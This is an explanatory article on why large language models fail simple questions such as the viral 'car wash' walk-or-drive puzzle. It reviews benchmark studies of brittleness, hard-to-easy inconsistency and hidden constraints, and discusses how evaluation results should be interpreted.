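# When AI models fail easy questions: what capability evaluations miss and how to report brittleness

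## What does a wrong answer to an easy question put in doubt?

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers, customers and governments judge what a model can do mostly by the share of answers it gets right on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with known answers. One weakness of this method is that models can be brittle, meaning that an answer may change between right and wrong when something irrelevant to the correct answer changes, such as the phrasing of the question or the software around the model. Models that solve hard problems in mathematics and programming also get some simple questions wrong, and people disagree about what those errors show.

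The best-known case spread across social media in February 2026. A user writes, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." Many chat assistants recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits the question to a Mastodon post by a user named Kévin (@knowmadd), who showed four assistants all recommending the walk. The puzzle is probably a few days older than that post. A Telegram repost, *I want to wash my car*, preserves the post's address, which contains a number corresponding to 15 February. By 11 February a reporter in Shenzhen was already trying a Chinese version on several assistants, according to HK01's *1個問題玩死各大AI模型*, which attributes the idea to an unnamed technology blogger. In that trial, Gemini 3 and Tencent's Yuanbao recommended driving, while ChatGPT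 and Grok recommended walking. On 13 February, 柯 (2026) described a similar ChatGPT screenshot that had gone viral on X in *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, and noted that some readers had got the right answer from ChatGPT themselves, so ChatGPT was giving both answers almost from the start.

### Opper's test of 53 models

Opper, a startup that sells access to many companies' models through one gateway, then tested models on the question. Mynavi News' *「50ｍ先の洗車場、歩くべきか、運転すべきか」* (2026) dates the results to 19 February. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes the method. Each model received the question with no other instructions, had to choose between "drive" and "walk", and had to fill in a field for its reasoning. Opper kept every provider's default settings. It called each model once, then ten more times with no memory carried over between calls.

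On the single call, 11 models chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk". Only one of nine Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.6) and one of twelve OpenAI models (GPT-5) answered correctly. The ten further calls gave the following results.

| Right answers in ten calls | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | GPT-5 |
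| 4 to 6 | GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 Flash, Sonar Pro |
| 1 or 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro EU, MiniMax M2.1, Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo, DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B |
| 0 | 33 models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and every Llama and Mistral model |

In the ten repeat calls, five models were always right, 15 were sometimes right and 33 were never right. Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse" on repetition, which is true only of the number of models that passed. That number fell because a model now had to be right every time instead of once. The share of right answers hardly changed, from 11 of 53 (21 percent) on the single call to 106 of 530 (20 percent) on the repeats, adding up his scores. Six of the eleven models that passed the single call missed at least once in the next ten, while GLM-4.7, which had failed it, was right six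 times. Even a perfect score is limited evidence of reliability, since a model that is right 95 percent of the time will score ten out of ten in about 60 percent of such tests.

Opper has a commercial interest here, because Wunderlich's report recommends that customers supply models with examples and context, and Opper offers features for doing that. But readers can check the counts, because Opper published every answer with its reasoning in its *10x run results*.

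These results also cover only the models available in February 2026. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, thinks the question no longer works as a test because it was all over Reddit and "it's been learned". That may be true of newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 chose "drive" when Opper polled it alone. But in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a larger poll run after the main test, 36 of 49 models still chose walking, including GLM 5, which had been right eight times in ten.

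A common retort to the test was that people would fail it too. Opper therefore had Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5 percent said "drive". That is about GPT-5's rate. (Wunderlich claims that people did better than 48 of the 53 models; his own scores make it 46.)

It is hard to know why the other 28.5 percent did not choose "drive". Wunderlich describes the respondents as people with "two buttons and no time to think". In the Hacker News discussion under felix089's *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* (2026), one reader complained that nobody had screened out people who tap the first button they see, or asked anyone for a reason. If everyone who read the question properly chose "drive" and everyone else tapped at random, the random tappers would have to make up 57 percent of the sample. That seems a lot, so haste may not fully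 explain the result. The question is also ambiguous. Another reader pointed out that it never states where the car is, and a third that customers often have to pay at a desk before they bring the car round. Some people also make the same mistake as the models. HK01's article faults certain assistants for recommending the car "to save time", arguing that a 50-metre walk takes only a minute.

People do much better with more care and clearer wording. In a study by Li and colleagues, trained volunteers judged 100 scenarios built on the same pattern and picked the required action 96.5 percent of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed.

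### Why one question gets two answers

The car wash question is an item, the kind of single question or task that makes up a benchmark. The prompt is all the text a model receives, and it often contains more than the item. Most commercial products put a system prompt before the user's words, with standing instructions about role, tone and rules. Opper used no system prompt, so its figures describe models in a condition few customers encounter. The difference can be large. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 20 of 20 trials when the prompt added only a short scheme for reasoning about the question. When the same scheme was part of a long production prompt, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one version of that prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

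Evaluators call the software around a model in a test a harness. It supplies prompts, tools and memory, and collects the answers. A chat app does much the same for an ordinary user. Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly in all ten of Opper's calls, but one person in the Hacker News discussion reported that in the Claude app it recommended walking. He said it switched to driving once he turned off the features that add the app's notes about him to the conversation. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how two people can test "the same model" and honestly report opposite results.

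Even with every word of the prompt held fixed, answers vary, because the software picks each piece of text partly by chance. At every step a model assigns a score $z_i$ to each candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word). The software turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. This drawing is called sampling, and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the answer hangs on one token, and at $T = 1$ "drive" has a probability of 70 percent and "walk" 30. Over many calls the model will be right seven times in ten. At $T = 0.7$, the setting Li and colleagues used, the same scores give "drive" 77 percent. As $T$ approaches zero the likeliest token always wins, so this model would be right every time, and a model that gave "drive" 40 percent would be wrong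 every time. An answer that never varies at low temperature therefore shows which option is ahead, and nothing about how narrow the lead is.

The answer usually depends on more than one token. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and each sentence they sample becomes part of the text from which they predict the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the question right in four of Opper's ten calls. Its reasoning started from the goal of washing the car in the correct answers and from the short distance in the wrong ones.

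Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, and some products let the user switch this "thinking" on or off. Chris Hay, an engineer quoted in the IBM article, says the models that fail the car wash question are typically small ones or ones with thinking switched off. Opper's scores partly support this. Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten in its reasoning version and never in its non-reasoning version. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice in ten tries, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older, lightweight model, was right every time. A Hacker News reader also reported ten right answers out of ten from GPT-5.2 with thinking enabled, where Opper, using default settings, had recorded none. Opper's reasoning field can't settle whether thinking first helps, because the published method leaves open whether a model filled it in before or after choosing,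 and a rationale written afterwards cannot improve the choice.

Performance is what a model did in a particular test, with a particular prompt, settings and number of attempts. Capability is what it can do under some reasonable set of conditions, whether or not it does so on a given attempt. GPT-5's seven out of ten is a measure of performance. To learn about capability, evaluators have to try other prompts, add examples, allow tools or give the model more time to think, which they call elicitation.

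### Three senses of "easy"

People shared the car wash question because it looked easy. But "easy" has at least three meanings in this debate, and each gives a different reason to be surprised by an error.

A question can be easy in the sense that most people answer it correctly. Surveys can measure this, but the result depends on who answers and how much time they get. The car wash question was easy in this sense in Rapidata's survey, though by a smaller margin than most people would have guessed; Wunderlich says he expected a far higher figure. A model's error on such a question shows that what is difficult for the model differs from what is difficult for people. That is useful to know for anyone about to give the model work that they would give to a person without checking.

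A question can also be short, in that few steps lead from what it states to the answer. Wunderlich calls the car wash question trivial because it takes one step: the car must be there, so drive. Shortness can be judged without a survey, but it doesn't guarantee that people will find the question easy, and 28.5 percent of them got this one wrong. Counting steps doesn't capture the difficulty of the one step here, which is to bring in a fact the question leaves out, which Li and colleagues call a hidden constraint, and let it overrule the number the question supplies.

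Finally, a question can be easier than another that the same model has solved. This is the only sense of "easy" in which a failure conflicts with the model's own record. If a model solves a long equation and then fails a shorter one of the same type, evaluators have found a hard-to-easy inconsistency. The car wash question alone cannot show such an inconsistency. A model that does olympiad mathematics and recommends walking has done well at one kind of task and badly at another, and the two have no common scale of difficulty, though much of the mockery in February 2026 assumed they did.

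### Two inferences

Most readers of Opper's table will be inclined to infer a missing capability from a wrong answer, for example that a model that recommended walking cannot work out that the car has to be there. Wunderlich reasons this way about the 33 models that were never right, writing that the correct answer "isn't accessible to them".

That is false for at least one of the 33. In Opper's records, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raises the possibility that the car itself must go into the wash, then chooses walking anyway. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the question to the same model with a distance of 100 metres. The model was right in none of 20 trials when given the bare question, but in 17 of 20 when the prompt had it set out the situation and the task before deciding.

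Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, make the general case. They gave 12 models 1,145 requests that some unstated fact makes impossible to carry out, such as an order to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined in 54.8 percent of them. When the researchers stripped away the task and probed for the missing fact, models that had gone along with the request could often supply it, and so Wu and colleagues call this a failure of "elicitation, not competence". (The 54.8 percent should not be read as a rate for everyday use, because they picked items that had already defeated a strong model.)

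A fair reply is that the hard part of the car wash question is noticing that it matters where the car is, and a prompt that asks about the missing fact removes that step. On this view, a wrong answer casts doubt on the model's ability to apply its knowledge about cars unprompted, but not on the knowledge itself. Users who type the bare question rely on that ability. The disagreement is about which conditions count as "reasonable" in the definition of capability, so more data on the car wash question will not resolve it.

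A single question is weak evidence about a whole class of questions. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on 142 everyday questions with a hidden constraint, and the models answered 84.2 percent correctly on average. When the constraint was that some object must be at the destination, as in the car wash question that went viral, the average fell to 61.5 percent, the lowest for any type of constraint.

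People just as readily infer sound reasoning from a right answer or a high score. Two models from the search company Perplexity, Sonar and Sonar Pro, were among the eleven that passed Opper's single call. They recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories, that food production uses energy, and that the walk would therefore pollute more than the drive. In the ten later calls, Sonar gave the same argument each time but concluded that the user should walk.

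A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason without any such giveaway. Li and colleagues point out that a model that recognizes the car must be at the car wash will answer "drive", but so will a model that has learned to treat driving as the safe answer to walk-or-drive questions. Their answers differ only when someone is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, in which case the first model recommends walking and the second still recommends driving. Both would get full marks on a benchmark made up entirely of questions like the original.

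## How often do models fail an easier question after solving a harder one?

To test whether a model fails an easier question after solving a harder one, researchers need pairs of questions in which one is clearly harder than the other. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConsisEval, a benchmark of such pairs.

Each hard question was made by adding to an easy one. In one pair, John has two houses with three bedrooms each, and the easy question asks how many bedrooms there are. The hard question adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are. Anyone who reasons out the number of windows has to work out the number of bedrooms along the way. In every pair, the hard question had to require all the steps or knowledge that the easy one requires, and something more.

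Yang and colleagues took their easy questions from three public benchmarks: 298 school arithmetic problems that need three steps, 164 short programming tasks, and 270 instructions with a single checkable condition, such as a word limit. GPT-4 drafted several harder versions of each question. Human annotators picked the best draft, checked that it was harder than the original and that its reference answer was correct, and fixed any errors.

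A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the researchers gave each question a probability of success. Let $a_i$ be the chance that a model solves the easy question in pair $i$ on one attempt, and $b_i$ the chance that it solves the hard one. The consistency score is the probability that the model solves the easy question, given that it has solved the hard one:

$$CS = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i b_i}.$$

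The consistency score is the model's average success rate on easy questions, with each pair weighted by how often the model solves its hard question. For example, a model might solve the easy question 100 percent of the time and the hard one 80 percent of the time in one pair, but only 50 and 20 percent of the time in a second pair. Its plain average on the easy questions is 75 percent, but its consistency score is 90 percent because most of its successes on hard questions come from the first pair.

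The January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score of the 19 models tested, at 92.2 percent. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus came within half a point of that average, and the weakest model, Baichuan2-7B, averaged 51.0 percent. GPT-4 Turbo scored 96.8 percent in mathematics, 91.8 percent in following instructions and 88.1 percent in programming. All of these models are now more than two years old, so their scores don't show how current systems perform.

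### What chance alone would produce

A model that makes occasional errors on easy questions will, by chance, make some of them in pairs where it solved the hard question. The 7.8 percent figure therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4 contradicted itself that often.

Suppose a model solves 95 percent of easy questions, and its errors are unrelated to whether it solves the harder question in each pair. If it solves the hard question in 600 of 3,000 pairs, it will miss the easy question in about 30 of those 600, or 5 percent. Any one of these failures might look striking, but together they show only that the model is right on 95 percent of easy questions. The 5 percent does not depend on how good the model is at hard questions. If it solved 900 of them, it would miss the easy question in about 45 of those pairs, which is again 5 percent. The count will also vary by chance, and anything from about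 20 to 40 misses in 600 pairs would be unremarkable.

Now suppose that 90 of the 150 or so easy questions the model misses fall in those 600 pairs. That is three times the baseline and far too many to be due to chance. It would mean the model does worse on easy questions when it can solve their harder versions. One possible explanation is that the model has learned the longer form of a problem so well that it continues past the answer when given the short form.

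The same comparison is possible with ConsisEval's published results. Writing $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for a model's average success on the easy and hard questions, the consistency score can be rearranged as

$$CS = \bar a + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{\bar b}.$$

The covariance is positive if the model tends to do better on the easy question in pairs where it does well on the hard one, negative if it tends to do worse, and zero if the two are unrelated. When it is zero, the consistency score equals ordinary accuracy on the easy questions, which is the chance baseline. The score would fall below that baseline if the model solved the hard question and failed the easy one more often than chance predicts.

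Yang and colleagues found that the consistency score was higher than easy accuracy for every model in every domain. The table restates their figures for three of the models as failure rates.

| Model | Domain | Fails the easy question, all pairs | Fails it after solving the hard one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Mathematics | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| | Instructions | 15.8% | 8.2% |
| | Programming | 14.5% | 11.9% |
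| Claude 3 Opus | Mathematics | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| | Instructions | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| | Programming | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Mathematics | 65.7% | 42.1% |
| | Instructions | 56.3% | 24.4% |
| | Programming | 85.1% | 36.9% |

On average, models failed easy questions less often when they had solved the harder version. Yang and colleagues suggest that answering the hard question correctly "benefits" answering the easy one. If they mean that one answer helps with the other, this contradicts their own derivation, which assumes that success on one question has no effect on the attempt at its partner. A more likely explanation is that both questions in some pairs are difficult. If a programming problem is obscure to a model, the model will tend to fail both versions, and those pairs are excluded when only pairs with a solved hard question are counted.

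These failures are still a problem for anyone relying on the answers. If a hard question contains the easy one, solving it should be strong evidence that the model can solve the easy one too. In mathematics, it was almost no evidence. Claude 3 Opus failed 3.5 percent of the easy problems overall and 3.4 percent of those whose harder version it had solved. Its errors were spread almost as if at random, which is less paradoxical than the usual description of these failures suggests.

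The relative consistency score measures how far a model has moved from this baseline. Yang and colleagues set the bottom of the scale at easy accuracy. For the top, they imagine a model with the same overall ability whose easy and hard successes line up closely, so that in every pair the easy question is ahead of the hard one by the same margin. The relative score is the distance covered between the two:

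$$RCS = \frac{CS - CS_{\text{low}}}{CS_{\text{upp}} - CS_{\text{low}}}.$$

For GPT-4 Turbo in programming the scale runs from 85.5 to 93.0 percent. Its consistency score of 88.1 is about a third of the way up, for a relative score of 34.8 percent. Llama 2 70B had a much lower consistency score, 74.7 percent, but a relative score of 81.5. It failed easy tasks often, though mostly where it failed the hard ones too. A weak model can therefore be more orderly in its failures than a strong one. (The top of the scale is a heuristic, since the strict mathematical limits turned out too loose to be useful.)

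### Single reversals

An average can hide individual pairs in which the model really is worse at the easier question. Finding these pairs requires asking each question several times. If a model has a 5 percent chance of getting a question wrong, it will fail four times in a row in about one of every 160,000 sets of four attempts. So if a model fails an easy question four times in a row and solves its harder version four times in a row, the failures are almost certainly not bad luck.

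Yang and colleagues examined pairs of easy and hard mathematics problems in which GPT-4's estimated chance of success was higher on the hard one, and sorted its mistakes into five kinds. In one case, the easy problem included an unnecessary detail, and GPT-4 reached the right answer but then took an extra step that made it wrong. In another, it correctly planned to use the time someone spent dancing on Tuesday, but then used Thursday's figure in the calculation. It also misread a question about the cost of travel as one about the cost of the tickets, counted from day 1 when the problem began at day 0, and made an arithmetic error in solving an equation. The first mistake fits the idea that a model may do more than an easy problem requires. The others look like errors that could occur on any problem, and the researchers say the deeper reasons remain unclear.

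Some of those pairs may also be due to luck. To save money on commercial models, Yang and colleagues made a minimum number of attempts at each question and continued only if all of them failed. Most estimates for a strong model therefore rest on that minimum. If the minimum were three attempts, a model with a true success rate of 95 percent on both questions would still appear better at the harder one in about 12 percent of pairs, or about 37 of the 298 in mathematics.

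These results also have no measured human baseline. Yang and colleagues put human consistency at 100 percent "theoretically", but they did not test anyone and left out carelessness, which a baseline needs to capture. A person who slips at random on 2 percent of easy sums would have a consistency score of 98 percent, however good they were at calculus. The easy questions had also been public for years, so models may have seen some of them in training, which would make the models look more consistent than they are.

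When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 2,500 arithmetic problems, its consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems, although a mixture of 80 percent hard and 20 percent easy did better than hard problems alone. Hard worked examples in the prompt also produced more consistent answers than easy ones.

### Fewer errors on easy questions, but no safe range

ConsisEval compares questions in pairs. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues instead placed thousands of questions on a scale by how hard they are for humans and measured how the error rate changed along it. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open project by the research group BigScience.

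The researchers tested models on five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions from basic to graduate level, and transforming information, for instance by pulling the domain out of an email address or rearranging an agenda. They gathered 15 natural phrasings for each task from various sources. To measure difficulty, they looked for a feature that matched people's sense of it, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. For science they used human ratings directly. They converted all of these measures to a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people that survey participants expected to fail.

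Zhou and colleagues report that models were right less often on questions that people find harder. The correlation was high in every task except addition for the BLOOM models. A person's sense of what is hard was therefore a fair guide to where these models would do worse.

The second is that models still made errors on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60 percent correct at the easiest level of any task. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect from the easiest questions up to medium difficulty.

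A model can fail easy questions much less often than hard ones and still make most of its errors on easy ones. Suppose its error rate is 40 percent on hard questions, 15 percent on medium ones and 3 percent on easy ones. Someone who gives it 1,000 easy questions and 50 hard ones will get about 30 wrong answers to the easy questions and 20 to the hard ones. If that person checks only the hard answers, as most people would, they will miss more than half the errors.

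In the study's second survey, participants judged whether models' answers were right. They accepted too many wrong ones for the researchers to call the combination of model and checker safe, except on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where anyone can check an answer at a glance. Newer models made checking harder in one respect. When they failed, those trained to follow instructions mostly gave a plausible wrong answer, while older models often produced something that was plainly not an answer.

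Zhou and colleagues call failures on easy questions "difficulty discordance", but these failures are not an excess over chance in the sense used above. A model that answers 90 percent of easy questions and 30 percent of hard ones correctly will produce many cases where it solved a hard question and missed an easy one. Its accuracy still falls as questions get harder, as a person would expect, but it makes too many errors on the easy ones.

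The lowest-rated questions were also easier in some tasks than in others. The anagram "efe" has a difficulty rating of 18, and most people will see "fee" at once. The three city questions printed as examples have ratings between 91 and 100, meaning that people expected nearly everyone to fail them. An error on even the easier ones is weak evidence that a model fails easy questions. Anagrams and simple science questions provide better evidence. The study also left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning, which the researchers acknowledged "may show different dynamics", and most leading models since then have been of that kind.

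### Uneven ability in 2026

The best-known recent comparisons are between different kinds of task. According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. The best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, was right 50.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.1 percent for people. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, called this pattern "jagged intelligence" in 2024. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, he wrote that some things work very well, others fail badly, and "it's not always obvious which is which".

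The contrast between the olympiad and clock-reading scores is real, but the two tasks have no common scale of difficulty, as with olympiad mathematics and the car wash question, and the scores may not come from the same model. They do show that an olympiad medal is a poor guide to whether a system can read a clock.

Many anecdotes also mix up strong and weak products. Karpathy made this point in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. He argued that people who try a free chatbot or its voice mode see silly mistakes, while people who pay for the strongest models see them restructure whole codebases, and the two groups talk past each other. In one clip of such a mistake, ChatGPT's voice mode agreed to time a mile run. The user stopped it after a few seconds, and it gave a time of 10 minutes and 12 seconds. According to R&D World, OpenAI's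 chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the voice model could not start a timer. The false answer was a fault, but it isn't evidence of how well OpenAI's best model reasons.

Some older failures have largely disappeared. Early models could not add 20 and 183. By 2024, Zhou and colleagues described that failure as past, although they gave "Add 3913 and 92" as the kind of prompt on which a later model might still fail. A more recent example is SimpleBench, a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. Its makers wrote it so that ordinary people would do better than models. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each model answers every question five times, is prompted to pick the most realistic of six options, and is scored on its average accuracy.

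The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 41.7 percent, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 76.4. Doroshenko's benchmark round-up has Claude Fable 5 taking the lead in June 2026 with 81.9 percent, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.6. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a record of the leaderboard on 8 September, has Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5, both above the human baseline, and the standard GPT-6 Astra about level with the baseline at 83.6. The introduction on SimpleBench's website still gives 81.9 percent as the best score and describes people as ahead of every model. Tabbit sells a browser with built-in AI models and marks its record as unverified, so the exact numbers need some caution.

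It is hard to say whether models have overtaken people on these questions, because the human baseline comes from only nine people who each answered 25 questions. With 225 answers, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 79 to 88 percent, and the true uncertainty is wider because people differ. A three-point lead is well within that uncertainty. But the 42-point gap between o1-preview and people has closed, so citing SimpleBench as proof that models lack common sense relies on an old result.

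An average over five attempts does not show whether a model gets the same question right each time. Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026 to test whether a model can solve elementary tasks, and slight variations on them, every time. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary prompts, some with images, covering 20 basic capabilities. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word.

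The results separate whether a model can answer correctly from whether it does so every time, which Zhou and colleagues could not easily do. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that when one success in repeated tries was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3 and 100 percent. When a model had to be right on every try, the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent. So the strongest models of late 2026 can do practically everything on this exam, yet the best of them gave at least one wrong answer in about one in 13 groups of questions.

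That is a much better result than GPT-4's, but the two scores are on different scales, and the 92.4 percent is not an ordinary accuracy rate. If each group involved ten attempts and every attempt were equally likely to go wrong, an error rate of 0.8 percent per attempt would produce this score. A model that is flawless on most groups and fails half the time on the remaining 7.6 percent could get the same score with an overall error rate nearly five times as high. The first model's errors are rare and random, while the second has particular weak spots, perhaps triggered by the variations in the prompts, that its users could learn to avoid.

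The exam also doesn't cover every kind of easy question. Its prompts make clear requests and have definite answers. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted it to do. This is one commentator's judgement, not a measurement, but Astra has the best score on the exam. Questions with a hidden constraint, like the one about the car wash, fall somewhere between clear requests and those where the model has to work out what the user wants.

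The exam may soon become harder to interpret. Google says that models improved significantly on it in the six months before its release, and the company ran a public competition until 15 December to collect everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Adding these questions will keep the exam difficult, but it will also lower scores even if no model has got worse, and the new scores will be a weaker measure of how often models fail the easy questions that people ordinarily ask.

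## Why do models get easy questions wrong?

Researchers have proposed at least five causes, and several can contribute to the same error. The evidence is much better for some than for others, and much of it comes from models that their developers have since replaced.

### A strong cue outweighs a hidden constraint

In the car wash question, the short distance is a salient cue that competes with the hidden constraint that the car has to be there. Li and colleagues tested whether this constraint makes distance irrelevant or is just one more factor, which a strong enough cue can outweigh.

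To tell these apart, they used seven open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model, so researchers can read off its exact probabilities instead of counting sampled answers. They gave each model the question, started its reply with "Final:", and computed how likely the next word was to be "walk" or "drive". The decision score is

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}).$$

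A score of zero means that "walk" and "drive" are equally likely answers. A score of +2.3 means that "walk" is ten times as likely as "drive", and a negative score means that "drive" is more likely. Li and colleagues computed the score at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They then did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

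In all seven models, the car wash curve fell with distance as the coffee-shop curve did, but from a lower starting point. This is the pattern expected if the constraint were just one more factor weighed alongside distance. If the constraint overrode distance, the curve would be flat and below zero at every distance.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Average shift due to the constraint | First distance at which "drive" leads for the car wash |
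|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

The constraint shifted Qwen3-4B's score the most, but the model's preference for walking to nearby places was so strong that it still favoured walking at every tested distance below a kilometre. GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly with a shift of only −2.5, about the same as Qwen3.5-27B, which answered incorrectly. GPT-OSS-120B barely preferred walking even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to change its answer. If a benchmark scored only the final answer, GPT-OSS-120B would appear to be the only one of the seven models that took the constraint into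 account.

None of the car wash curves was flat, which is better evidence than the similarity in shape that Li and colleagues emphasize. They report a correlation of at least 0.80 between the two curves for every model, but any two curves that fall as distance grows will correlate. A sloping curve does not always lead to errors. When the researchers varied the price of a cheap shop that could not do the job, five of six models rejected the shop at every price, although their scores still changed with the price.

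The sweeps also measure the probabilities a model gives to each answer before it writes anything. GPT-OSS-120B favoured the correct answer, driving, on all six phrasings of the car wash question in the sweeps, but gave it only once or twice in Opper's ten calls. The wording differed slightly between the two tests, and Opper's also let the model write out its reasoning. So the sweeps explain how cue and constraint combine in an immediate answer, but only partly explain what users see.

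The same researchers' Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) evaluates sampled answers from 14 models, including closed ones, to 500 prompts. These include the 142 everyday questions with a hidden constraint described earlier. The models did best when a precondition failed, as when someone plans to drive on a flat tyre (93.3 percent), and when the means could not do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot (91.0 percent). They scored 83.9 percent when a business did not offer the service and 81.7 percent when a required step or opening time got in the way. Questions like the car wash one averaged 61.5 percent and were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6 percent on these questions and Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4 percent.

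HOB also supports the idea that a strong cue causes the errors. In 19 scenarios, Li and colleagues wrote the same cue at three strengths. For example, the car wash was "literally 50 meters" from the front door, a ten-minute walk away, or about two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0 to 76.1 to 84.3 percent as the cue weakened.

It is less clear why the car wash type is so much harder than the rest. Questions of this type appear in HOB only with cues about distance or speed, and distance cues were the hardest kind, at 74.0 percent. Some of the gap may therefore come from the cue rather than the constraint.

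### The parts work, but the combination does not

A model can also fail when the question states nearly everything needed to answer it. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem about a girl called Alice, who has N brothers and M sisters. The question is how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

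GPT-4 answered four versions of the question, each with different small numbers, 60 times each. It was right nearly every time on one version and almost never on another. Luck cannot explain this difference, because if GPT-4 had the same 50 percent chance of being right on every version, nearly all its scores would fall between 37 and 63 percent. The pattern was the same whether the prompt asked for careful thought or just the answer.

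GPT-4o had the best average over the four versions, 58.9 percent, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 50.7 and GPT-4 at 48.0. Most of the other models scored below 40 percent, and many never answered correctly. Wrong answers clustered on particular numbers, so asking a model several times and taking the most common answer would not have helped.

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint of the study, lists the numbers in the four versions as 3 brothers and 6 sisters, 4 and 2, 1 and 4, and 4 and 1. These differences don't look as if they should matter. But the preprint also describes the order of brothers and sisters as part of what defines each version, so more than the numbers may have changed. The researchers chose these four versions after rounds of experiments in which they had already seen success rates fluctuate, so numbers picked at random might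 produce smaller swings.

To test whether the models lacked a basic skill, the researchers kept the wording of the opening sentence, again with small numbers, and changed the question. One control asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, another how many siblings Alice has, and a third how many girls there are in total. The large swings mostly disappeared, and models that had almost never solved the original did well.

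The control about the total number of girls is much better evidence than the one about Alice's sister. A model can answer the question about Alice's sister by copying the number of brothers from the text, but copying a number gives a wrong answer to the original question. The total number of girls is M + 1, the same answer as in the original, and to get it a model has to infer from "she" that Alice is a girl and add her to her sisters. Models that can do this have the arithmetic and vocabulary for the original problem. They apparently fail it because it also requires switching from Alice's viewpoint to her brother's.

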